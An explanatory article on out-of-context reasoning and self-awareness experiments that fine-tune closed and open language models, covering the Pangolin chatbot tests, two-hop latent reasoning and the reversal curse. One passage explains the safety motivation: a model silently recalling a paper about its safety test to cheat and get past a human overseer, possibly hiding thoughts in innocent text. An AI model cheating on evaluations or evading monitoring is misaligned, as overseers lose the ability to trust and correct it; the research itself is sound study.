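# Out-of-context reasoning and self-awareness experiments on fine-tuned closed language models

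## How a closed model is fine-tuned and tested for reasoning outside the prompt

Out-of-context reasoning is a language model's ability to reach a conclusion by reasoning from premises it learned in training, when neither the premises nor the reasoning steps appear in its prompt or output. From 2023 on, researchers outside the large AI companies studied this ability by fine-tuning a trained model on a small set of documents made for the experiment, then asking it questions that none of the documents answered outright. Many of the models belonged to OpenAI, which let customers fine-tune versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and some of their successors without releasing the models' weights. In related experiments on self-awareness, researchers fine-tuned a model in the same way, then asked it what habits it had picked up or how it would respond to a given prompt.

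### Weights, fine-tuning and chat-format data

A language model consists of an architecture, which specifies the computations and their order, and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which those computations use. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). This computation is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and runs another forward pass. Training sets the weights. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model on its own has no documents to consult, so whatever it can later tell a user about Paris or German grammar is stored in the weights.

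Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a much smaller dataset. For a chat model, the dataset consists of short conversations with up to three kinds of message: a system message with general instructions, a user message with a question, and an assistant message with the reply. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, used examples in which the user message asks for the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney and the assistant message gives 16,900 km. They trained only on the assistant messages. For a prompt x and a reply with tokens y₁ to yₙ, supervised fine-tuning in its standard form lowers the quantity

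L = − Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the current weights produce. The sum runs over the reply alone. Training therefore makes "16,900 km" more likely after that question, and puts no pressure on the model to produce the question.

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the older GPT-3, which had no chat training. The fine-tuning service let them split each document into a prompt and a completion, and trained the model only on the completion. Statements of fact don't split naturally into a question and a reply, so they put every document entirely in the completion, and the model learned to produce all of it.

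### What the researcher sends and what comes back

GPT-3 and its successors are closed models, so OpenAI keeps the weights and outsiders can use the models only through the company's service. Anyone can download, train and inspect an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama. A fine-tuning API is a paid service that trains a closed model on a customer's file and gives the customer access to the trained model.

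According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, the researcher uploads a text file of at least ten examples, one complete example per line, names the model to start from and chooses a few settings. These include the number of epochs, or full passes through the file; the batch size, which is the number of examples used for each adjustment of the weights; and the learning-rate multiplier, which scales the size of the adjustments. A smaller learning rate may help to avoid overfitting, in which a model memorises the file and learns little that generalises, according to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference page.

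Minutes or hours later, the service returns an identifier for the new model, and the researcher sends prompts to that identifier as to any other OpenAI model. OpenAI also keeps copies from the last three epochs. Before release, the company tests the new model in 13 categories of harmful content and blocks it if too many answers fail. A fine-tuned model can be fine-tuned again. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on choices that followed hidden preferences, then trained the resulting models to report those preferences.

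OpenAI suggests starting with 50 good examples, but the experiments used far more. Plunkett and colleagues used 5,000, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained each model on 30,000, and the largest job in *Connecting the Dots* used 96,000. Most people will soon be unable to repeat such work, because OpenAI will stop accepting new self-serve fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027.

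The customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the data from earlier training. OpenAI also doesn't disclose how the fine-tuning works, as Binder and colleagues point out. They could identify the method for the open-weight Llama 3.1 70B, which they trained through another company, Fireworks. It used a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training changes while the original model stays fixed. OpenAI may or may not use the same method. Berglund and colleagues report a learning-rate multiplier of 0.4 for GPT-3, meaning 40 percent of the pretraining rate, but the actual rate is unknown because the pretraining rate is a trade secret. For the LLaMA models in the same study, they report the rate itself, 0.00001.

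Treutlein and colleagues list the lack of access as a limitation. In their example, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on their tests, but the two models may differ in architecture and fine-tuning method as well as in size, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of size. In defense of their results, they say that their basic method assumes nothing about the pretraining data and that Llama 3 gave similar results on the one task where they tried it. These points seem sufficient for judging whether an ability exists, but they help much less in explaining what produces it or how it grows.

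Outsiders can measure only the text a closed model returns and, for some models, the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used these probabilities to check whether training had made a correct name even slightly more likely than a random one, including in cases where GPT-3 never wrote the correct name. They could not examine the internal activity that produced the text or the probabilities.

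### In the prompt, in memory, or worked out

Owain Evans, a co-author of four of the six studies in the table below, wrote a short primer on the subject, *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (2026). It gives the example of asking a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that may write freely will write that Swift was born in 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won that year, and then answer with his name. These written steps are a chain of thought. Once the model has written the year, the second step is an ordinary question about 1989. If the model is told to answer immediately and still produces "Camilo José Cela", the year never appears in the text, so the model presumably combined the two facts within its forward pass. Each stored fact that the model must retrieve is a hop, so this is a two-hop question.

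Out-of-context reasoning contrasts with in-context learning, in which a model learns a task or fact from the prompt without any change to its weights. For example, a user might paste in three translated sentences and ask for a fourth, but the model won't retain what it learned after the conversation ends. To test out-of-context reasoning, researchers fine-tune the model, which changes its weights, and then prompt it without including the training material.

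Evans defines out-of-context reasoning a little more broadly than is needed for the fine-tuning experiments. His definition includes a model solving a long sum without written working, where the prompt contains every number and only the steps are missing. In most of the experiments that follow, the prompt also leaves out the premises.

A correct answer does not show how the model reached it. Berglund and colleagues give the example of a model that answers a question about the weather in German, which it could do for three reasons. The prompt may tell it to answer in German, or the training file may have contained the same question and answer, which the model repeats from memory. In the third case, the one they are interested in, the file contained only two statements, that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. The prompt then asks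 how Latent's AI would reply to a question about the weather. Neither "Pangolin" nor "German" occurs in the prompt, so to reply in German the model has to connect the two statements and act on them.

Memorisation is the harder of the two alternatives to exclude. A web page might pair Taylor Swift's birth year with Cela, and Evans acknowledges that researchers often can't be sure a model has reasoned. They therefore look for questions that nobody is likely to have written down. Fine-tuning works better because researchers can invent the facts. No document from before the experiment describes Pangolin or gives the location of City 50337, and researchers can search the whole training file to check that it doesn't contain the answer.

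The Swift and Pangolin cases are deductive because the training text states each premise and the model has to combine them. In inductive cases, no text states what the model has to find. Treutlein and colleagues define these cases using a latent z, a hidden value such as the identity of a city. One procedure generates training documents from z, each a partial and indirect clue. Another generates test questions that differ in form from the documents and that the model can answer well only if it has worked out z. In one example, Paris is called City 50337. The documents give its distances to far-off cities, and the questions ask which country it is in or what people commonly eat there. A single distance leaves a circle of possible places on the globe, so the model has to combine information from many documents.

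Two-hop and inductive reasoning probably differ in when the reasoning happens. Evans places two-hop reasoning in the forward pass, as the model answers. In some inductive cases, part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit thousands of examples, so the conclusion may already be in the weights before anyone asks the question. Evans groups self-description with the inductive cases. For example, a model trained on risky financial choices, in data that never mentions risk, describes itself as risk-loving. Binder and colleagues treat self-prediction, in which a model predicts its own answers, as related to out-of-context reasoning but distinct from it.

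### Why the model may not write out its steps

Tests of out-of-context reasoning bar the model from reasoning in writing before it answers, partly because doing so changes what is measured. A model that writes "Swift was born in 1989" has put the missing premise into its context, which makes the task easier. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on one benchmark, even with rephrasings and variants added to the data, while models that reasoned in writing before answering succeeded. According to the paper, these models combined several separately learned facts in their written reasoning. A test that allowed this could not show what the model can do without it.

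The other reason is safety. Berglund and colleagues took up the subject because of situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it. Suppose a model recalls a paper about the safety test it is sitting and uses it to cheat. If it can do so only by writing the recollection down, a human overseer can read the plan and stop it. Only a model that makes the connection silently gets past such an overseer. (They set aside the possibility that a model hides its thoughts inside innocent-looking text.)

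The rule against written reasoning is easy to enforce when the answer is a number or a single letter, but harder with free text. Berglund and colleagues could not block written reasoning outright. They read ten replies per task for each prompt that did not invite it and found none that contained it. Prompts that did invite it gave no significant advantage, so the rule seems to have had little effect on GPT-3's performance. The 2026 result suggests that it would reduce the performance of newer models, which are trained in written reasoning, by much more.

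### Where the term came from

The phrase "out-of-context" goes back to *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, which Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and co-workers presented at a workshop in 2023. A fuller version that October, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov et al., 2023), uses the term "out-of-context learning" because the useful information affects the answer without appearing in the question's context, and because the name prevents confusion with in-context learning.

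In one experiment, researchers replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned the open-weight model Pythia on questions and answers about the strings. Separate training documents linked each string to a name, with one random tag marking the true links and another marking the false ones. The model came to rely more on links with the truthful tag, even for new strings that the training data had no questions about. For comparison, they also tested plain in-context learning by printing the link directly before each question.

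Berglund and colleagues borrowed the term "out-of-context", with credit, and gave what Evans regards as the first definition of out-of-context *reasoning*. Suppose a prompt x and a training document d are related in a way that can be seen only with a real understanding of both. A model M reasons out of context if d influences its output M(x). They admit that they have no rigorous definition of "understanding". Influence can be tested directly by fine-tuning one copy of the model with the document and another without it, then comparing the two. Some later summaries are looser. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes the ability as recalling specific facts from training that are not in the context, which would include simple recitation.

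### Which study trained which model

| Study | Closed models trained | Open-weight models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Krasheninnikov and colleagues | none | Pythia, T5 |
| Berglund and colleagues, *Taken out of context* | GPT-3 (four sizes) | LLaMA-1 (7B, 13B) |
| Berglund and colleagues, *The Reversal Curse* | GPT-3 (several sizes) | Llama-1 (7B, 13B, 30B) |
| Treutlein and colleagues | GPT-3.5; GPT-4 on four of five tasks | Llama 3 on one task |
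| Binder and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini | none |

"B" stands for billions of weights. In *Taken out of context*, the largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights and the largest open-weight model has 13 billion, so a difference between the two columns may be due to size.

*The Reversal Curse* also tests GPT-4, but Berglund and colleagues did not fine-tune it and only asked it about real celebrities and their parents. They call their conclusions from this test somewhat tentative because they did not know what was in GPT-4's training data. The study's controlled evidence comes from GPT-3 and Llama-1.

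## Acting on facts that were only described in training

Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on a description it saw only in training. They invented seven chatbots, each with one task. For example, Latent AI's Pangolin answers in German, Aardvark gives a country's international calling code, and Albatross answers every question wrongly. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 and LLaMA-1 on sentences describing these tasks, without any examples of the seven chatbots performing them. The test prompt names a chatbot, gives it an input such as a question about the weather, and stops where the reply should begin. To pass the test for Pangolin, the model has to reply in German, not just state that Pangolin does.

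### Repetition fails and paraphrase works

In the simplest version, the training file contained one sentence about each chatbot, copied 300 times. Berglund and colleagues trained the largest GPT-3 on this file for up to five epochs and then gave it 100 questions per chatbot. Its average score over the seven tasks was at most 6 percent. GPT-3 without fine-tuning scored 2 percent, and they attributed the gap to noise in the automatic grading of one task. Training for one epoch gave a better score than training for five.

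The researchers then had ChatGPT reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin". Some versions added information, but the researchers checked by hand that none showed the behaviour itself. With the reworded descriptions in its training data, GPT-3 scored 17 percent. It is unclear why varied wording matters so much. Perhaps a model can fit 300 identical sentences by memorising one string of words, whereas 300 different sentences have little in common except the fact.

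Adding examples of other chatbots' behaviour raised GPT-3's score further, to 37 percent. The researchers included descriptions of three chatbots that they did not test, with 50 examples of behaviour for each, so that the model could learn that such descriptions predict what a chatbot does. When the file repeated its descriptions instead of paraphrasing them, the examples did not help, and GPT-3 stayed at the level of the untrained model.

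The table gives the scores by task for the file with both paraphrases and examples, averaged over three training runs.

| Chatbot | Task | GPT-3 (175B) | LLaMA-1 (13B) | LLaMA-1 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka | Say "I am helpful, harmless, and honest" | 100% | 98% | 76% |
| Raccoon | Give the opposite of an adjective | 70% | 31% | 51% |
| Aardvark | Give a country's calling code | 60% | 0% | 0% |
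| Narwhal | Say whether a text is positive or negative | 10% | 35% | 15% |
| Kakapo | Pick out the name in a text | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Pangolin | Reply in German | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Albatross | Answer incorrectly | 0% | 0% | 1% |

The Quokka task requires the same sentence for every input, so a high score needs little more than recall. Aardvark is better evidence of out-of-context reasoning, because the model must combine the description with calling codes it learned in pretraining. Under this prompt, GPT-3 scored zero on Pangolin, the standard example of the method.

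Across the four sizes of GPT-3, the average score rose from 10 percent in the smallest to 14, 29 and 37 percent. Berglund and colleagues also report a rise for LLaMA-1, but the scores in the table average about 22 percent for the 7B model and 23 percent for the 13B, a difference too small to show a trend. Some of the growth in GPT-3 is also unrelated to out-of-context reasoning, since larger models do these tasks better even with the description in the prompt. Given enough data, even the smallest GPT-3 could recall and state what a chatbot does, so small models seem to fail at turning the description into behaviour.

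A model might do well only because its entire training file is about chatbots. To test this, the researchers mixed ordinary web text into the file, and scores fell only modestly even when the file was 80 percent web text. The wording of the test prompt had a larger effect. When they wrote the question as a line of Python code, the largest GPT-3's score dropped from 37 to 19 percent.

### Makers, news sources and rewards

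In the harder, two-hop version, the prompt replaces the chatbot's name with a label such as "Latent's AI assistant" or the assistant with a 64k context window, and separate training documents link these labels to the name. The best score was 9 percent, from LLaMA-13B, which is much smaller than GPT-3. Scores on most tasks were close to zero. The exception was the German task, where GPT-3 replied in German to most of the test questions when given one of the prompts. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context reasoning can explain this, but one task out of seven, under one prompt, is weak evidence. The result is also surprising because GPT-3 scored zero on the easier form of the same task, although that test used a different prompt.

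Real training data contains both true and false descriptions. To imitate this, the researchers gave two conflicting descriptions of each of 60 chatbots, one labeled TechNews and the other BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the fine-tuning data also stated the task without naming a source, and this statement matched one of the two descriptions. The researchers then tested whether GPT-3 could state the tasks of the remaining 20. When 75 percent of the unsourced statements matched TechNews, GPT-3 gave the TechNews version in 92 percent of cases, and at 90 and 100 percent it almost always did. When the statements matched both sources equally often, it gave the TechNews version in 60 percent of cases. This agrees with Krasheninnikov's finding that Pythia relied more on links with a truthful tag. But GPT-3 only had to state the task, and early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description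 were inconclusive.

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a description can change what a model learns later. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot descriptions and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The prompt asked how Pangolin would review a film. For a reply y, the score was

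R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 · german(y),

where sentiment(y) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how positive the review is, and german(y) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. Nothing in the English prompt hints at the large bonus. A control model, whose training file lacked the Pangolin descriptions, never found it and levelled off at about 0.94. The model trained on those descriptions was replying in German 88 percent of the time after 500 training steps, with a score of about 9.2.

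This effect is far larger than any in the table, and a weak initial tendency was probably enough to produce it. A model that occasionally replies in German receives the bonus when it does, and training then reinforces those replies. Low scores on the direct test may therefore understate how much a description can affect behavior after further training.

### Descriptions that conflict with examples

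None of the examples in the chatbot files conflicted with the descriptions of the seven tested chatbots. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) tested a case where examples and descriptions did conflict. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant refuses every medical question, such as how to treat an infected ear, but gives advice about broken objects. The same file contained statements that the assistant does give advice about certain other body parts, which never came up in the conversations. A model that generalized from the examples would refuse to discuss those parts too, whereas one that followed the statements would help.

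To isolate the effect of the statements, they compared this model, M, with a model D trained on the conversations alone. Their measure is

s · [ log(p_M(help) / p_M(refuse)) − log(p_D(help) / p_D(refuse)) ],

where s is +1 if the statement calls for help and −1 if it calls for refusal. A positive value means that the statements moved the odds in the direction they describe. The average was 0.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.94. Meinke and Evans equate this with a rise from a 1 percent chance of helping to 3 percent, though by the formula 0.58 takes 1 percent only to about 1.8 percent. On either figure the model goes on refusing almost every time.

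GPT-3, which had no chat training, was tested on a different task, writing short profiles of teachers. In the training examples, 80 percent of teachers from European countries are men and 80 percent from African countries are women, or the reverse. A description then states that nearly all teachers are women in a country missing from the examples, such as Italy. In the four sizes of GPT-3, from 0.4 to 175 billion weights, the descriptions shifted the odds by 0.31, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.52. The increase from the smallest model to the largest is small, given that the largest has more than 400 times as many weights. The shift was greater in Llama-2, at 1.46 for the 7B version and 0.99 for the 13B. OpenAI's undisclosed training settings make the two families hard to compare, but these results don't support the idea that descriptions influenced the big closed model more than the small open ones.

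The model may simply have linked "female" with "Italy", since the two words appear near each other in the training file. To test this, Meinke and Evans wrote descriptions that mention only a country's cities and asked about the country, and in another version replaced "male" and "female" with words such as "men" and "women". The shift in the largest GPT-3 fell from 0.52 to 0.22 and 0.35 respectively. Across all the models and variants, the effects were positive and nearly all were statistically significant. This rules out matching of identical words as the explanation, but a looser association between related words, such as "women" and "female", could still explain part of the effect.

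### Naming the chatbot from its behaviour

Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the chatbot test in *Out-of-Context Abduction*. They showed a model a chatbot's behaviour and tested whether it could identify the chatbot. This requires abduction, which is inference to the most likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 300 questions and answers describing Pangolin, Albatross (which in this version gives only wrong yes-or-no answers) and a new chatbot, Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of the behaviour.

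At test time, the prompt contains a conversation in which the assistant has already behaved like one of the three, followed by a question about its name and how it behaves. The fact that connects this behaviour to a name is only in the weights. The researchers ran 100 conversations for each number of sample replies.

With no sample replies, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49 percent of the time. After one or more German replies, it did so at least 84 percent of the time and gave the next most common name, Axolotl, less than 1 percent of the time. GPT-4o failed to identify Albatross and Axolotl, and vowel-heavy replies even made it less likely to say "Axolotl". GPT-4o-mini failed to identify any of the three.

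One success in six combinations of model and chatbot is a modest result, and Imran and colleagues describe two possible explanations for the success. GPT-4o may have recognised the behaviour as replying in German and then retrieved the name that goes with it. Or German text may activate everything the model associates with German, which after this fine-tuning includes the word "Pangolin". The researchers suggest distinguishing the two by asking which chatbot would *not* have written these replies. GPT-4o should then answer "Pangolin" only if it is relying on mere association.

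They also examined whether a description speeds up later training, much as Berglund and colleagues had done with rewards. They trained GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies in which the share of words beginning with a vowel rose from 30–40 percent in the first round to over 90 percent in the last. The model that had already learned the three descriptions reached 50 percent in its own replies after four rounds, while a model without them needed all seven. The descriptions made no significant difference for GPT-4o-mini.

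GPT-4o's answers about its own name only partly support the idea that it worked out which chatbot it was being trained to behave like. It called itself Axolotl more often during the early rounds, but the rate peaked at round two and had fallen below its starting level by round six, while the advantage in behaviour appeared only from round four. Imran and colleagues think the model may have forgotten the name as training went on, which would fit both findings but is hard to verify from outside.

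### Joining two facts learned apart

GPT-3's poor results with Latent's assistant left it unclear whether language models in general have trouble joining two stored facts or GPT-3 was just a weak model. This is hard to settle with questions about the real world, because a model may have seen the first name and the answer together in pretraining. Yang, Kassner and colleagues left out questions where that might have happened in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*

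Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, removed this shortcut by inventing both facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The test question is which city Russ's spouse was born in. They made 693 of these two-fact chains and trained the models on both facts of every chain, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, to give the models practice in combining facts. They kept the other 243 chains for testing. They then varied where the facts came from.

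| Source of the two facts | Models tested | Accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
| Both invented, in the prompt | Llama 3 8B | Above chance |
| One invented, one real and known from pretraining | Llama 3 8B | About 20% |

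When the facts were in separate documents, all four models knew the individual facts and did well if they could write out the steps, but without those steps they did no better than picking a city at random. In the two open-weight models, where the probabilities could also be checked, the right city got no more probability than a random one. GPT-4o did no better than models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so using a stronger closed model did not fix this failure.

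Success with facts from the same document is weaker evidence of reasoning, because training can link "Russ" directly to "Showing" when both appear in one text, and the model may never need Hay. Putting facts about three other couples between the two facts lowered accuracy. Facts about ten couples lowered it to chance, although the model still gave the right answers slightly more probability than random ones. When both facts are in the prompt, the model only has to connect them, without recalling either from training.

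The last row of the table is the strongest evidence that a model can combine two facts without writing out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B, for instance, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked for a property of her favourite language, such as its release year. Nadia is fictional, so no text from before the experiment could link her to that year. Llama 3 got about 20 percent of such questions right, although it knew the real-world fact only about 65 percent of the time. Balesni and colleagues did not run this version on GPT-4o, so the cleanest demonstration of two-hop reasoning comes from a small open-weight model.

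The order in which a model stores facts can't fully explain why it fails to combine two invented facts but can combine an invented fact with a real one. A language model processes text through its layers in a fixed order, so it can use Hay's birthplace only if that fact is stored in a later layer than Russ's marriage. If storage order were the only problem, about half the chains should still work. The researchers also forced Llama 3 to learn the marriages in its early layers and the birthplaces in later ones, and it still failed. An attempt to train the model to represent the middle name internally while it read the question failed too.

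Balesni and colleagues guess that the model learns "Hay" in two unconnected roles, as a word to output after "Russ" and as a name to look up when the question is about Hay. Writing the name down solves the problem because the model then reads its own output as input. They say they can't explain why the model succeeds with half-real chains. One possibility is that Scala, unlike Hay, already appeared in both roles many times in pretraining. Work on real facts suggests a similar weakness. According to the survey of earlier studies in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), models often retrieve the middle fact correctly and then fail to use it in later layers.

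Newer models did better with real facts in results published at the end of 2025. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built questions from largely unrelated facts. One asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year that equals 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. GPT-4 got 9.7 percent of two-hop questions and 3.9 percent of three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 and 34 percent. With four hops, every model was at or near chance.

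To get the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. The numbers are unrelated to the answer but give the model more tokens over which to compute before it replies. Without them, Gemini's scores fell to 46 and 18 percent and Opus 4's to 17 and 5 percent. Gemini's scores are somewhat less certain because Google does not let users switch off Gemini's written reasoning. Greenblatt suppressed it with a workaround and marked any reply with visible reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning significantly inflated the scores at a bit less than 10 percent.

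These results also settled a question from January 2023, when Leo Gao asked on the forecasting site Manifold whether language models would be able by 2026 to add, without writing out any steps, the atomic number of uranium and the mathematician Euler's age at death. He expected models to keep struggling with such combinations. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right sum in 128 out of 128 attempts.

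Recalling facts seems to limit these models more than combining them does. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75 percent of four-hop questions. Using better-known facts had a less consistent effect, raising Opus 4's accuracy from 31 to 52 percent but lowering Gemini's from 60 to 53 percent.

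None of these models was fine-tuned for the test, so the improvement applies to facts from pretraining and does not change GPT-4o's failure with two invented facts. The difference between pretraining facts and invented ones may also explain the uneven results with the chatbots. When a prompt names Aardvark, the model needs one invented fact, and the calling codes come from pretraining, like Scala's release year. When a prompt names only the maker, the model needs two invented facts in a row before it can use anything it already knew, and the best score on those prompts was 9 percent.

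## Why a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A"

While working on the chatbot tests, Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland noticed a failure that involves only one fact. A model trained on the statement that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can answer who Tereshkova was, but it may be unable to answer who the first woman in space was. *The Reversal Curse*, by Berglund and colleagues, names this failure and tests it in three experiments. It finds that training a model on "A is B" makes it no more likely to produce A when given B.

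### Invented celebrities

For the main experiment, GPT-4 made up celebrity names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. In one group of 30 facts, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another 30, the description came first, as in a sentence identifying the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" as Uriah Hawthorne. A third group gave each of its 30 facts in both orders, in separate documents. The researchers never tested GPT-3 on the third group, but included it so that the model could learn that such facts can be reversed.

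Models had passed the chatbot tests only when trained on paraphrases, so each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. Facts in the third group had 30 wordings for each order. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting 3,600 short documents through OpenAI's service, then asked about the first two groups in new wordings. The largest GPT-3 gave these results.

| Order in training | Asked in the same order | Asked in reverse |
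|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 percent is partly a result of exact-match scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero under every change the researchers tried. They trained the smallest GPT-3 with 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size, trained it again on a file of 40,000 documents, and repeated the experiment on Llama-1 7B.

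A score of zero can still hide partial learning. From the description-first group, GPT-3 had learned to answer a description with one of a few dozen names, and those names could crowd out "Daphne Barrington" even if training had made her name somewhat more likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared probabilities. For each name-first fact they gave the model ten prompts containing the description d, and checked whether

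P(correct name | d) > P(random name | d),

where the random name was a wrong one from the same training file. If training had created even a weak link from the film to Daphne, the correct name should come out ahead on average over 30 facts, whether or not the model ever wrote it.

The comparison covered three training runs at each of four model sizes. None of the 12 runs showed a statistically significant difference between the probability of the correct name and that of a random one. In 11 of them, the correct name was on average slightly less probable, so a bigger sample seems unlikely to have uncovered a link. The model with 175 billion weights did no better than the one with 350 million.

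GPT-3 can infer "B is A" from "A is B" when the fact is in its prompt. After three worked demonstrations, all four sizes of the model reversed the fact with 100 percent accuracy, except that the smallest scored 96.67 percent in one direction. The problem must therefore lie in what the model stores during training or in how it retrieves that information.

Berglund and colleagues are cautious about calling this a failure of logic, because a language model is trained to predict text, not to state what follows from it. But people often write the same fact in both orders, so a good predictor of human text should assign "B is A" a slightly higher probability after training on "A is B", and GPT-3 did not.

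### Real parents and reversed instructions

In the second experiment, the researchers asked GPT-4, without fine-tuning it, to name the parents of 1,000 real celebrities. It answered correctly 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Then they asked GPT-4 to name a child of each parent. It named the celebrity at least once in ten attempts for 33 percent of the pairs. (A chart in the same paper gives 28 percent, perhaps an average over the attempts.) For example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name him as her son.

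This is weaker evidence than the GPT-3 result, mainly because GPT-4's training data is unknown. The researchers plausibly suspect that text about celebrities rarely names the parent first, but they couldn't check. They also selected only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals, which would affect questions about Mary Lee Pfeiffer more than questions about Tom Cruise. The original Llama-1 models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child, so privacy training can't be the whole explanation.

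In the third experiment, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters on instructions worded either "Answer [question] with [answer]" or "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]", together with 1,000 examples of the instructions being carried out. On 100 further questions, the models scored above 80 percent if the instruction had put the question first and below 7 percent if it had put the answer first. They attributed the lower scores to chance.

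### What one training step changes

A toy model shows why training in one direction can leave the other untouched. Suppose its whole vocabulary is Daphne, Uriah, the film and the symphony. It keeps a table of scores in which W(v, u) is the support that input u gives to output v, and it turns the scores for the current input into probabilities:

p(v | u) = exp W(v, u) / Σ_w exp W(w, u).

Training on "Daphne is the director of the film" means lowering the loss L = −log p(film | Daphne). The gradient, which tells training how to change each score, is

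∂L/∂W(film, Daphne) = p(film | Daphne) − 1,
∂L/∂W(v, Daphne) = p(v | Daphne) for the other three outputs,
∂L/∂W(v, u) = 0 for every input u other than Daphne.

If all scores start at zero, every probability is 25 percent. One step of size 1 raises W(film, Daphne) by 0.75 and lowers the other three scores for Daphne by 0.25 each. The probability of "film" given "Daphne" rises from 25 to about 48 percent. The probability of "Daphne" given "film" depends on W(Daphne, film), which the step did not change, so it stays at 25 percent, the same as for Uriah. After a thousand more steps, the probability of "film" given "Daphne" would be close to 100 percent, and the probability of "Daphne" given "film" would still be 25 percent.

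Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this in 2024 for a simplified one-layer language model. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) summarises the proof as showing that when a model is trained on "A is B" from zero weights, the probability of B given A approaches one, while the probability of A given B never rises above chance.

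GPT-3 processes every word with the same weights, rather than keeping a separate column of scores for each, so a training step that changes what it retrieves for "Daphne" could also change what it retrieves for the film. Berglund and colleagues only sketch an explanation of why it doesn't. The update may add information about the film to the model's internal representation of Daphne. Updating the film's representation too would make sense, but the gradient depends only on how well the model predicted the film from Daphne, not on future questions about the film.

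The GPT-3 runs trained the model to produce Daphne's name, because the loss covered the whole document, but the name often came at the beginning. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) points out that in "A is B" the model learns to predict A from only the start-of-sentence marker, whereas the reverse question requires it to predict A after "B is". This training makes the model more likely to start sentences with A in general, without linking A to B.

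### The same failure in pretraining

Two other groups found the failure without relying on fine-tuning, which matters because invented facts and fine-tuning might be special cases. In 2023, Roger Grosse and co-workers studied pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights using influence functions, which estimate how much one extra training example would change the probability of a given output. According to Berglund and colleagues, when a model was given A, training texts with A before B did far more to make it answer B than texts with B before A. The reversed texts seemed to help only by making B more likely overall, much as the gradient account predicts. Mandarin-to-English examples likewise did little for English-to-Mandarin translation. These estimates rest on a series of approximations, and outsiders can't repeat them because the models are private.

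Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each beginning with the person's full name. The models failed completely when given the details and asked for the name. The reversal curse therefore doesn't come from adding facts to a finished model.

### Reading the text backwards

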